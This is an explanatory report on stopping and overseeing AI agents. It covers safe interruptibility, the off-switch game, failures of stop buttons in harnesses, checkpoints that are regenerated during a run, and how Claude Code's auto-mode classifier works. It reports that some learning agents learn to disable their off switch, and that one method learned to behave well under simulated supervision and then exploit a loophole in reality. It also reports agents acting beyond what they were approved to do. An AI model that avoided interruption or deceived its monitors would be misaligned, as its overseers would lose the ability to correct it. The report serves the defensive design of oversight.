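`chance of an action = θI × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)`

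A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The interruption policy might be to stand still or back away from a cliff. *I* is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. The warehouse robot, if safely interruptible, would keep going outside.

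Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. In a small example based on theirs, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or move and earn 1 per step. After it moves, an overseer interrupts half the time by forcing a step that earns nothing. Each reward counts half as much as the one before.

Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 in total, and staying is worth 1.8. The agent should therefore move. Two common learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of moving differently:

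- **Q-learning** adds the reward to half the value of the best next action. The best next action is worth 2, so moving is worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, whether or not the overseer interrupts.
- **Sarsa** adds the reward to half the value of the next action the agent actually takes. A forced step earns nothing now and leads to later rewards worth 1, so an interrupted move is worth 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. With interruptions half the time, the average is 1.75.

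Since 1.75 is less than 1.8, Sarsa learns to stay put and avoid the overseer. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action it would have chosen instead of the one it was forced to take. They also prove that even an idealised agent that can learn any predictable, computable environment can be made safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense.

The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so θ must start below 1 and rise towards it. As a result, a stop signal sometimes has no effect. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − 1/log(*t*), where *t* is the number of steps. After a million steps, about 7% of stop signals would still fail. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an emergency stop on a customer database.

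### Ignoring interruptions has a price

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on whether the learning rule takes changed actions into account. The paper covers any situation in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, including interruptions, safety limits and broken motors. Off-policy learning had looked like the reason for the difference, because Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns about the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa, the corrected version of Sarsa, also learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

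The study tested four methods in small simulated worlds. In the first, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. In the third, it chose between a real task and a simulated one, both with a loophole that earned extra reward. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its behaviour and stopped it if it used the loophole in the simulation.

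| Method | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries the loophole openly, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries the loophole openly, and the supervisor stops it |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task, where nobody intervenes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation, then uses the loophole in reality |

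Evolution strategies, which search for whatever policy earns the most reward, learned to deceive the supervisor. Q-learning earned less, but Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably preferable because its attempts reveal the loophole. Q-learning also drinks the whisky, because it ignores the damage to its later actions just as it ignores interruptions. Designers can sometimes avoid this by having the agent learn from drunken moves as part of its environment, while still treating the overseer's interruptions as changes to its actions.

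These results don't transfer directly to the migration agent. A language model usually doesn't retrain during a run, so pressing stop on Saturday won't teach it anything lasting. The risk comes if the developer later trains the model on similar runs and counts the interrupted ones as failures. Developers also usually train such agents with policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise total reward, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

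Whether a running agent obeys a written request to stop depends on the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) found this with older models, and also found that a stop enforced by the harness worked every time.

### An agent with a reason to let itself be stopped

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning to avoid the stop button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better by leaving the button working. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

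Let *U* be the action's value to the person, which may be negative, and let switching off be worth 0. A person who always chooses correctly allows the action only when *U* is positive. The expected values are:

- `act at once = E[U]`
- `wait = E[max(U, 0)]`
- `switch off = 0`

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

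Suppose the migration agent is considering deleting the old snapshots. Deletion is worth 10 points if nobody needs them and −30 if somebody does. With a 20% chance that somebody needs them, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the overseer blocks the deletion if somebody needs the snapshots.

The last column below assumes a less careful overseer, who allows 86% of harmful deletions, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, and refuses 3% of harmless ones:

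| Chance that deletion is harmful | Act at once | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait for an error-prone overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

As the agent becomes certain, the gain from waiting for a perfect overseer falls from 6 points to zero. With the error-prone overseer, the gain is negative at 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. An off switch would make the trip less safe, because the car has correct information about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it.

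When they model people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the mistakes happen mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says these assumptions are typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

A designer could make the robot more likely to wait by making it less certain, but a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants often proposes the wrong action. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, and an agent with a command line has a great many.

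### What happens when the agent becomes certain?

An agent could also become certain without consulting the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide alone. Critics call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

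One reply is that an agent could know the engineer's preferences perfectly and still not know a relevant fact, such as that an auditor will need the snapshots on Monday. Asking is still valuable if the engineer knows that fact. And if the agent is certain and right about everything that matters, the engineer has nothing to correct.

This reply is sound but limited, because the engineer most needs to stop an agent that is certain and wrong. In the game, such an agent has no reason to wait, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Building the right amount of doubt into an agent is therefore a poor substitute for a stop enforced by the harness, though it is a useful addition.

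### Being stopped in time

Even if an agent always stops when told to, an interruption prevents harm only if the overseer can notice the problem, decide to intervene and stop the agent before the harm happens.

This works well for harm that builds up slowly. An engineer who checked the log every four hours could have noticed that new orders were going only to the new host before more than 1,600 had built up, instead of after 12,800. But checking every four hours would not protect the snapshots, which the agent can delete in seconds. At PocketOS, where a single call did the damage, a person watching the screen would have had almost no chance to intervene.

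Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the best evidence on when people interrupt agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. They let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the study can't show how many of those turns needed intervention.

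Anthropic's automated analysis of the reasons people gave for interrupting Claude found that 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Another 5% changed the requirements. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among these common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

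Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times Claude stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a request, 12% to ask for credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. An agent's questions can therefore make up for some of the oversight that a busy person doesn't provide, but Anthropic notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

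Most turns in this study lasted less than a minute, so many of the interruptions probably came from people already at their screens. The results are weak evidence of whether an engineer would notice a problem at three in the morning. They also predate auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, from August 2026, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. When an agent works for longer stretches, people have fewer natural occasions to check on it, unless software alerts them to important changes.

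### What a stop leaves behind

Pressing stop may not stop an action already under way. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested this in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. In one mode, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its work. An engineer who saw that message after trying to stop a deletion could reasonably, but wrongly, think the data was safe.

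Joshi lists other ways a stop can go wrong. If an approval request stays on the screen after the stop, a late click on "allow" can still run the step. A restart after a crash may also continue work that somebody deliberately stopped. These examples come from one developer's experience and tests, so they show what to check for but not how often such failures happen.

Even a stop that works perfectly can leave the system in a harmful state if it comes halfway through the traffic switch. Some customers would be on each host, and the two databases would diverge further with every order while the agent was frozen.

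The interruption policy in Orseau and Armstrong's definition offers a way to handle this, because an interrupted agent doesn't have to freeze. The engineer could choose a different response for each stage:

| Stage when the stop arrives | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Copying a table | Cancel the current batch and keep the old database in service |
| Switching traffic, with all new orders also on the old host | Send all customers back to the old host |
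| Switching traffic, with some orders only on the new host | Pause new orders and call the engineer |
| Deleting the old database | Halt immediately |

Under Munirathinam's proposed standard for stop requests, the agent should similarly complete only the smallest step needed to leave things safe. But the agent or the harness has to be able to identify that step. The engineer can press stop without predicting the agent's route, but can't prepare a safe response for a stage that nobody foresaw. Deciding how to stop therefore requires much of the forecasting that interruption seemed to avoid.

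Safe interruptibility doesn't help an agent keep its work in a state that is easy to leave, and may make this harder, because an agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong recognised this problem for planned stops. A robot that shuts down at two o'clock every night should prepare for the stop without resisting it, and they suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

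### Can the agent carry on afterwards?

After an interruption, the agent first has to find out what it has already done. *Work Agents* (2026) points out that an outside action may finish before the agent records the confirmation. Suppose the engineer stops the migration agent just as it sends 500 orders to the new host. Sending them again could create 500 duplicates, but if the agent assumes they arrived, they may be missing, so it has to check the new host. Joshi recommends recording each action before it starts if it will change something, and marking unfinished ones "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

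Returning the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't solve this. As *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains, a rollback restores the agent but not the databases, mailboxes or payment systems it has already changed. The restored agent may have no memory of orders it has sent.

Software meant to manage resumption often gets it wrong. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five widely used agent frameworks and found that no two followed the same rules. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash but not after an interruption, and an older version of pydantic-graph couldn't resume after a crash mid-step.

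Khan also tested several processes trying to resume from the same human approval at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. Letting only one process claim each approval fixed this. The tests show that these faults exist in particular versions, but not how often they affect real users. The faults matter most for actions such as payments, where one approval should never lead to two transfers.

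*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) says that for a clean change of course, cancelled work must have no new effects, new work should inherit only information that is still valid, and useful results should survive. For the migration, this means making sure that no old command is still running, discarding test results for tables that have since changed, and keeping the tables that copied correctly.

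Agents also have to understand the new instruction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop. Each task allowed up to 30 model calls. About 60% of the way through a run, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of tasks when it was told about an added requirement and 13% when it wasn't. Mistral Large 3 completed under a quarter when told. Most successful runs finished within about ten actions of the interruption. No model failed more than five of the tasks it had completed without the update, so the interruption itself rarely caused a failure.

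Zou and colleagues found that agents often carried on with outdated assumptions after a user updated the task. In one failed run, the user asked how much longer it would take to walk than to drive to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent could acknowledge the message, but it left the old starting point in the website's form and reported the wrong comparison. A successful run changed the form and recalculated both routes.

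Zou and colleagues mainly compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the new information. A comparison with agents that had the full instruction from the start would show how much of the failure came from the interruption and how much from the difficulty of the task. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested a different kind of interruption, in the middle of a model's reasoning, and found severe drops in performance, according to Zou and colleagues.

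The web tests also did not cover reversing completed work, the hardest part of stopping a migration. Each interruption supplied useful information and left the agent's earlier progress valid. An engineer who stops the migration on Sunday evening may need the agent to move thousands of orders back to the old database while customers keep placing new ones.

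## How could checkpoints be regenerated while the task runs?

An engineer can't prepare a response for a stage that nobody foresaw, but software could work out new checkpoints when that stage appears. A regenerated checkpoint is one that a person or program creates, moves or renews during the run because the plan or situation has changed. It depends on a trigger, which is a condition that software monitors to tell when a checkpoint is needed. Researchers have already built most of the necessary parts, though often for other purposes, such as guiding robots.

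### The procedure

1. With each approval, record what it allows and which facts it depends on, with a way to check each fact.
2. Watch those facts, and compare the agent's actions with its current plan.
3. When a fact fails or the plan changes, hold back the agent's next action that would change anything. The agent can still read files and logs.
4. Have the agent write out the remaining steps, as far as it can foresee them.
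5. Mark every step that is irreversible or goes beyond the limits the overseer has set.
6. Keep the approvals whose facts still hold, and cancel the others.
7. Put a checkpoint before each marked step that has no valid approval. If the agent can't continue without an answer, ask the overseer now, and only about what has changed.
8. Just before each marked step, check the facts behind its approval again. If one has failed, go back to step 3.

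The agent can keep reading in step 3 because it often has to investigate a problem before it can propose a solution. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a similar staged approach. The overseer first allows limited exploration. The agent then looks for a plan that needs no further permission, and any request for more access goes to the overseer separately.

An agent may be able to list only its next few steps. This matters less than it did for the recalculated schedules, which needed a success rate for every step to the end of the task, because a step added later is marked when it enters the plan. Step 3 still needs a safe response prepared for stages such as the traffic switch, where a pause can do harm.

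### The weekend migration

Suppose the engineer wants to sleep on Saturday night and therefore approves the traffic switch in advance. By Friday evening, the record contains three approvals:

| Approval | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|
| Copy all tables with the copying tool | The tool works on every table, and the old host has enough free disk space |
| Open a connection between the two hosts | No other computer can use it |
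| Switch traffic at 3 a.m. on Sunday | The copy is complete, its tests have passed, and the snapshots exist |

The only checkpoint left is the one before the agent deletes the old database.

At nine on Saturday morning, the copying tool stops at the orders table because the old host's disk is full. Software holds back the agent's next change. The agent inspects the disk and proposes a new plan: delete the old snapshots, copy the orders table in pieces, test the copy, switch traffic at 3 a.m. on Monday, and delete the old database.

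The software marks both deletions as irreversible. It also marks the traffic switch, because the engineer set a limit that no order may exist only on the new host without approval. It then checks which of the three approvals still apply. The first still applies to the tables the tool has already copied, but not to the orders table. The second still applies because the connection hasn't changed. The software cancels the third because the copy won't be complete by Sunday.

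The engineer gets one message, about the full disk and the new way of copying orders. The engineer approves copying in pieces but refuses to let the agent delete the snapshots, and tells it to move them to the company's backup storage. This answer changes the plan again, so the software repeats the procedure and produces a new list:

| Checkpoint | Change | What the engineer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
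| Before removing the snapshots from the old host | New | Evidence that the company can restore the copies in backup storage |
| Before switching traffic on Monday | Replaces Friday's approval | Record counts and test results for the final copy, and the location of the snapshots |
| Before deleting the old database | Kept, with more information | The name of the backup that will remain |

On Saturday evening the agent decides to copy the remaining pieces in a different order. No approval depends on the order, so the software updates the plan without contacting the engineer.

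The software has to recognise a command as outside the limits before the agent runs it, because watching the facts alone won't prevent the agent from causing harm. If the agent opened the firewall to the whole internet, the database would already be exposed by the time the software detected that other computers could connect. The record can also be incomplete. If a colleague needs the old database for a report on Tuesday and nobody has written this down, the procedure will treat the deletion as safe to propose.

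### Which approvals survive a change?

In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does much of this sorting for customer-service agents. It stores permissions and facts, each with a version number, in a graph where an arrow from one item to another means that the second depends on the first. When an item changes, the software updates only that item and everything downstream of it.

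Suppose a customer authorises flights for two passengers, then changes the second passenger's date. The second passenger's flight and price are no longer valid, but the first passenger's booking stays approved. If the new flight costs $120 and the customer had set a limit of $100, the agent asks only whether to raise the limit for that passenger.

The system also avoids unnecessary questions. If it is missing a fact, two values that follow from that fact, and a separate approval, it asks only for the fact and the approval, then works out the values itself. It asks separately about consequences that the customer might not notice. For example, if a customer pays for a $348 flight with a $500 certificate that gives no change, approving the payment doesn't count as accepting the loss of $152.

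For the migration, one chain would run from the orders table to its record count, then to the test results and the approval of the traffic switch. Copying the table again would invalidate the count, the results and the approval. Somebody has to specify these links beforehand, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on correct specifications.

Regenerating checkpoints while the task runs requires a record of where each permission came from, not just a list of current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has already scheduled a data export when the organisation withdraws the authority of the agent's manager. The export should stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it can go ahead if somebody else had independently granted the same permission.

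Some of the relevant facts are about the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that each grant should state which changes to the agent or its task leave it valid. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the next action is minor. For example, if the company replaced the model on Saturday, the engineer might want to approve the traffic switch again, even though the databases had not changed.

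### Watching a plan as it runs

For more than fifty years, researchers in AI planning have studied how to monitor a plan as it is carried out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. One program, STRIPS, wrote the plan using a description of each action, including the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan.

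PLANEX used a triangle table, which lists the facts that each action supplies and shows which later actions need them. From this table it could find the facts required to finish the plan from any given step. Suppose the robot starts in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. After every action, PLANEX works down a list like this one until it finds a row that is true:

| Facts | What the robot does |
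|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | Stops, because it has reached the goal |
| The robot and the box are in room 2, and a door leads to room 1 | Pushes the box through the door |
| The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms | Goes to room 2 |
| None of the above | Waits for STRIPS to make a new plan |

Because PLANEX starts from the goal, it skips steps that have become unnecessary. If a push fails and the box stays in room 2, the second row is still true and the robot pushes again. Fikes and colleagues noted that replanning after every step would remove many of these problems, but it took too much computation at the time. Today's agents can revise their plans constantly, but asking a person about each revision still takes a lot of that person's time.

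PLANEX checked whether a plan could still work, not whether anyone had approved it. When the migration agent opened the firewall, the two hosts could connect, which met a condition the plan was missing. A supervisor like PLANEX would therefore have let the agent continue. So the record has to include the reasons for an approval as well as the conditions for success.

*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) came closer to this. It describes a planning program that monitored the facts behind its choices, including its reasons for rejecting alternatives. When one of these facts changed, the program could add steps, remove steps or switch to a different plan. If a plan involves landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh and the city becomes foggy, the program looks for an alternative. If the goal is to load every package in Pittsburgh and another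 package arrives, it adds a step.

Both kinds of change could occur during the migration. A colleague might create a table for gift cards on Saturday, and "copy every table" would then include it. Or, because of a sale, the engineer might have decided against closing the shop for an hour, and the company might then cancel the sale. Closing the shop could then be the safest way to switch, so it would be worth asking the engineer again.

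Veloso and colleagues tested their program mainly on small artificial problems. It found a solution faster when a shortcut appeared during planning, but saved less time when the shortcut appeared late. They were still working on how to decide whether a change justified a new plan. That decision matters for oversight because it determines how often the engineer is called.

Later systems could monitor more complicated conditions. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) expresses conditions as logical formulas that can refer to time. For example, a formula could require every new order to reach both hosts within 60 seconds.

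Checking facts has costs too. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, calculated when a check is worthwhile. In the simplest case:

`value of a check = chance that the fact has failed × (value of the best plan if the agent finds out now − value if it finds out by failing)`

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new host is too small for the database. If the agent finds out before copying, the company can rent a larger host, and the outcome is worth 80 points. If it finds out when the copy fails, the outcome is worth 40. Checking the host's size first therefore adds 0.1 × (80 − 40) = 4 points on average, so the agent should do it if the check itself takes away fewer than 4 points.

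An earlier check is better only if it leaves better options. A driver gains little from learning about a traffic jam hours before reaching it, because the jam may clear and a later warning may still leave time to take another road. Checking before an irreversible action matters more, because a mistake may leave no alternative. If deleting the old database without a usable backup would lose 1,000 points, a 2% chance that the backup is faulty makes testing it before the deletion worth 20 points.

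### Acting on events instead of the clock

Engineers who design automatic controls also have to decide when a controller should act. In periodic control, it measures and corrects a system at fixed times. In event-triggered control, it acts only when a variable leaves an acceptable band, as a thermostat does when a room gets too cold.

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared the two sampling methods mathematically. In their simplest example, random disturbances push a variable away from zero. The unit of time is chosen so that, without correction, the average squared error grows by one per unit.

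- With a reset to zero every *h* units of time, the squared error grows from 0 to *h* between resets, so it averages *h*/2.
- With a reset only when the variable reaches *d* or −*d*, the average time between resets is *d*² and the average squared error is *d*²/6.

If both methods correct equally often on average, then *h* = *d*², and the periodic method has three times the squared error. The ratio rises to 3 + √3, or about 4.7, for a conventional periodic controller, which applies a steady correction until the next measurement instead of an instant reset.

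This result applies to a single variable with purely random disturbances, when the controller can measure it continuously and reset it immediately. The advantage was larger for unstable systems with long gaps between corrections. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extended the comparison to a class of more complicated systems, and event-triggered control again did better at the same average rate.

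The method works well only when measurements are far more frequent than corrections. That division of work carries over to a system where software checks facts every few seconds and a person answers only occasionally. The result doesn't show that event-triggered checkpoints would make an engineer 4.7 times as effective, because an engineer can't instantly reset a migration to a perfect state, and deleting the snapshots is a sudden loss with no gradual drift before it.

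The band also has to leave time to respond. If the new host must never be more than 60 seconds behind, an alert at 45 seconds might give the engineer time to act, but a delay that hovers around 45 seconds could set off one alert after another. Designers of physical controls face the same problem, and *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* points out that any real system needs a minimum time between events. Its results indicate that event-triggered control with such a gap can still do better than periodic control. For oversight, a minimum gap makes sense for repeated warnings about a delay, but not for irreversible actions, since the second deletion in a minute may be the harmful one.

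### Which trigger is best?

Each trigger misses different problems:

| Trigger | What it misses | How often it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Change of plan | Departures that the agent doesn't write into its plan, and plans that were wrong from the start | Often, if every small revision counts |
| Exceeded limit | Dangers that nobody measures or set a limit for | Rarely with a wide band, but repeatedly near its edge |
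| Irreversible action | Harm that builds up through reversible steps | About 8 times in 1,000 tool calls, at the average rate Anthropic measured |
| Uncertainty | Confident mistakes | Depends on the threshold |
| Age of approval | Changes soon after the approval | At regular intervals, even if nothing has changed |

The most obvious time to regenerate checkpoints is when the plan changes, but reviewing a plan too often can damage it. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) tested how much of an agent's program a reviewing model should be able to change while the program was running. The agent completed 13 of 20 file-management tasks when the reviewer left the program alone. When the reviewer could replace the rest of the program, the agent completed 15 or 16 tasks with a reviewer that reasoned at length, and between 10 and 13 with a fast reviewer.

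In two failed runs, the reviewer wrote a workable replacement program and then interrupted it with another revision. When Ning and colleagues protected programs from revision for five tool calls, the model produced 19.4% less text, but one fewer run out of 20 succeeded. A regeneration procedure could similarly give a new plan time to work, as long as the protection didn't apply to irreversible actions.

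A checkpoint triggered by irreversible actions doesn't depend on the plan. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a supervising model receives a request before each irreversible action by an agent in a simulated office. It can let the action proceed or replace it with another, but it can intervene only once per run. It loses points for missing a mistake or for breaking work that would have succeeded. This trigger would protect the migration's snapshots. It might not apply when the agent starts sending orders only to the new host, because the first few are easy to undo.

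An agent's uncertainty can show that it is struggling, but the number of alerts depends heavily on the settings. After *LEASH* hands a task to a stronger model, it has the weaker one propose an action at every third step. It sets its uncertainty threshold at the level that 10% of steps exceeded in 99 reference tasks. If a run of 1,000 steps had similar scores, about 33 proposals would exceed the threshold. The system therefore allows at most six checkpoints per run, and stops after two have changed the stronger model's action. This cap limits how often the overseer is interrupted, but the greatest danger could come after it has been reached.

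An age limit on approvals is the simplest trigger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often tires people, while asking too rarely leaves outdated approvals in force. If the engineer had to renew approval every four hours from 6 p.m. Friday to 4 a.m. Monday, the agent would ask 14 times, often at night. Shraga and colleagues' validity horizon is more selective because it makes approvals expire sooner only when conditions are changing quickly or near a limit.

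These triggers are more useful if they don't all alert the engineer. When the plan changes or an approval expires, the software can recheck the recorded facts and alert the engineer only if an approval has failed or the new plan contains a risky step that nobody has approved. The software can then respond to small changes without interrupting the engineer as often. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* makes the related point that several tool calls may carry out one decision, so a new call doesn't always need a new approval.

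### Who should raise the checkpoint?

The agent can request checkpoints itself, because it has the most information about its next steps and can explain why it proposes to change the plan. But agents often fail to recognise when they should ask for a checkpoint, and they can lose the instruction to ask when the harness summarises a long run. Their requests are therefore a useful addition, but the engineer shouldn't depend on them.

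A separate monitor can examine every action without relying on the agent to recognise its own mistake. Ma and colleagues built such a monitor to preserve safety requirements when the plan changes. A monitor that checks one action at a time can still miss a pattern, such as 12,800 orders building up on one host.

An orchestrator, the software that coordinates several agents, can see all of their work. Suppose one agent is copying tables while another is freeing disk space. Each may follow its own instructions, but the approval of the traffic switch depends on snapshots that the second agent is about to delete. Only a system that can see both tasks would detect the conflict.

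*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) combines all three. In its design, a written specification lists the mandatory checkpoints and the agents that may request additional ones. A monitoring layer examines each interaction and can allow it, block it, remove unsafe content or send it to a person. The orchestrator handles problems that involve several agents and can propose changes to the agents and their permissions. A fixed program compares each proposal with the specification before the change takes effect, so the orchestrator can't extend its own authority.

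Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times on each of three specifications, with deliberate faults in half the runs. The prototype shows that software can intercept actions and record decisions in this way. A script approved every request for human review, so the runs didn't test whether a person would make good decisions at the resulting checkpoints.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is the clearest example of a widely used system that creates stops during a run. It decides whether to stop each action when the agent attempts it, so it doesn't need a list of planned steps.

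According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, any rule that forbids an action or requires a prompt applies before the automated classifier. Tools that can only read or search run without a check, as do actions covered by a narrow permission from the user. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because people can review those changes later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

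The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same information more carefully. Anthropic found that the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but also let more of the dangerous ones through.

More than twenty default rules for what to block cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier also considers what the user has authorised, and interprets this narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these has to leave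 auto mode or run the command personally.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which can be late. If the classifier blocked every tenth call, the agent would make 200 calls before manual approval resumed, unless it asked a person sooner.

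In long runs with no interface for asking questions, Claude Code ends the process when it reaches either limit. This is reasonable for a coding task, but it could leave a migration halfway through the traffic switch. An engineer using this mode would need separate software to return the system to a safe state.

Auto mode does part of what the regeneration procedure requires. It detects risky actions after the plan has changed, but its classifier has limited information about whether an earlier approval is still valid. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or most tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier and malicious text in a web page from reaching it. But if the engineer wrote, "Delete the snapshots once the backup has passed its test," the classifier could receive the command that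 ran the test without the result showing that the test had failed.

Anthropic has begun to give the classifier some of the missing facts. The classifier now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved code changes. It also gets information about whether a destination for code is public or private.

A record of what each approval covers might also help a classifier judge whether the user has consented to an action. In most of the missed dangers that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the risk but wrongly treated an earlier message as consent. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the original request had been stored with a precise scope, the classifier would have had less to interpret.

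Other tools often omit the last check before an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined three popular frameworks for building agents. LangChain matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once a person confirms. Neither rechecks the approval rules or the outside world when the action runs. OpenAI's framework ties an approval to a particular call and its exact details, so the agent can't substitute a different command. But the approved command can still have different effects if the database has changed since approval.

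The same study examined 17 published security flaws in which an agent product did more than somebody had approved. In five, the approval stayed valid even though something it depended on, such as a script or configuration file, had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product's action went beyond what the approval covered. Rechecking the facts an approval depended on would address the first problem, but the second requires a more precise record of what was approved.

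### Do regenerated checkpoints work better than fixed ones?

No published experiment appears to have compared fixed and regenerated checkpoints using the same long tasks and human overseers. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' graph of approvals. They tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shopping tasks, with another model simulating the customer. The agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs without the system, and in 8 with it.

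Most of that comparison shows the benefit of checking permissions at all. A more relevant test used only the airline tasks and varied what the software did after a change. When it cancelled every earlier approval and requested everything that was missing, 18 of 150 runs contained an unsafe change. When it cancelled only the affected approvals and asked only the necessary questions, 6 did. Limiting only the cancellations or only the questions left 16 or 21 unsafe runs, so the benefit seems to come from combining them.

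The researchers also built a set of artificial cases in which permissions or facts changed before an action. They limited how many missing items the user could supply, and measured how often the system reached the permitted outcome without doing anything unsafe:

| Treatment of earlier approvals | Up to 4 answers | Up to 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse them without checking | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cancel all of them | 37.5% | 79.2% |
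| Cancel the affected ones and ask for everything missing | 69.4% | 91.7% |
| Cancel the affected ones and ask only what is necessary | 91.7% | 100% |

When a fixed checkpoint has passed and nobody looks at it again, the agent reuses the old approval. Making extra answers available made no difference to this method because the agent never asked the user again. Cancelling every approval was safe but used up the available answers on questions the user had already settled.

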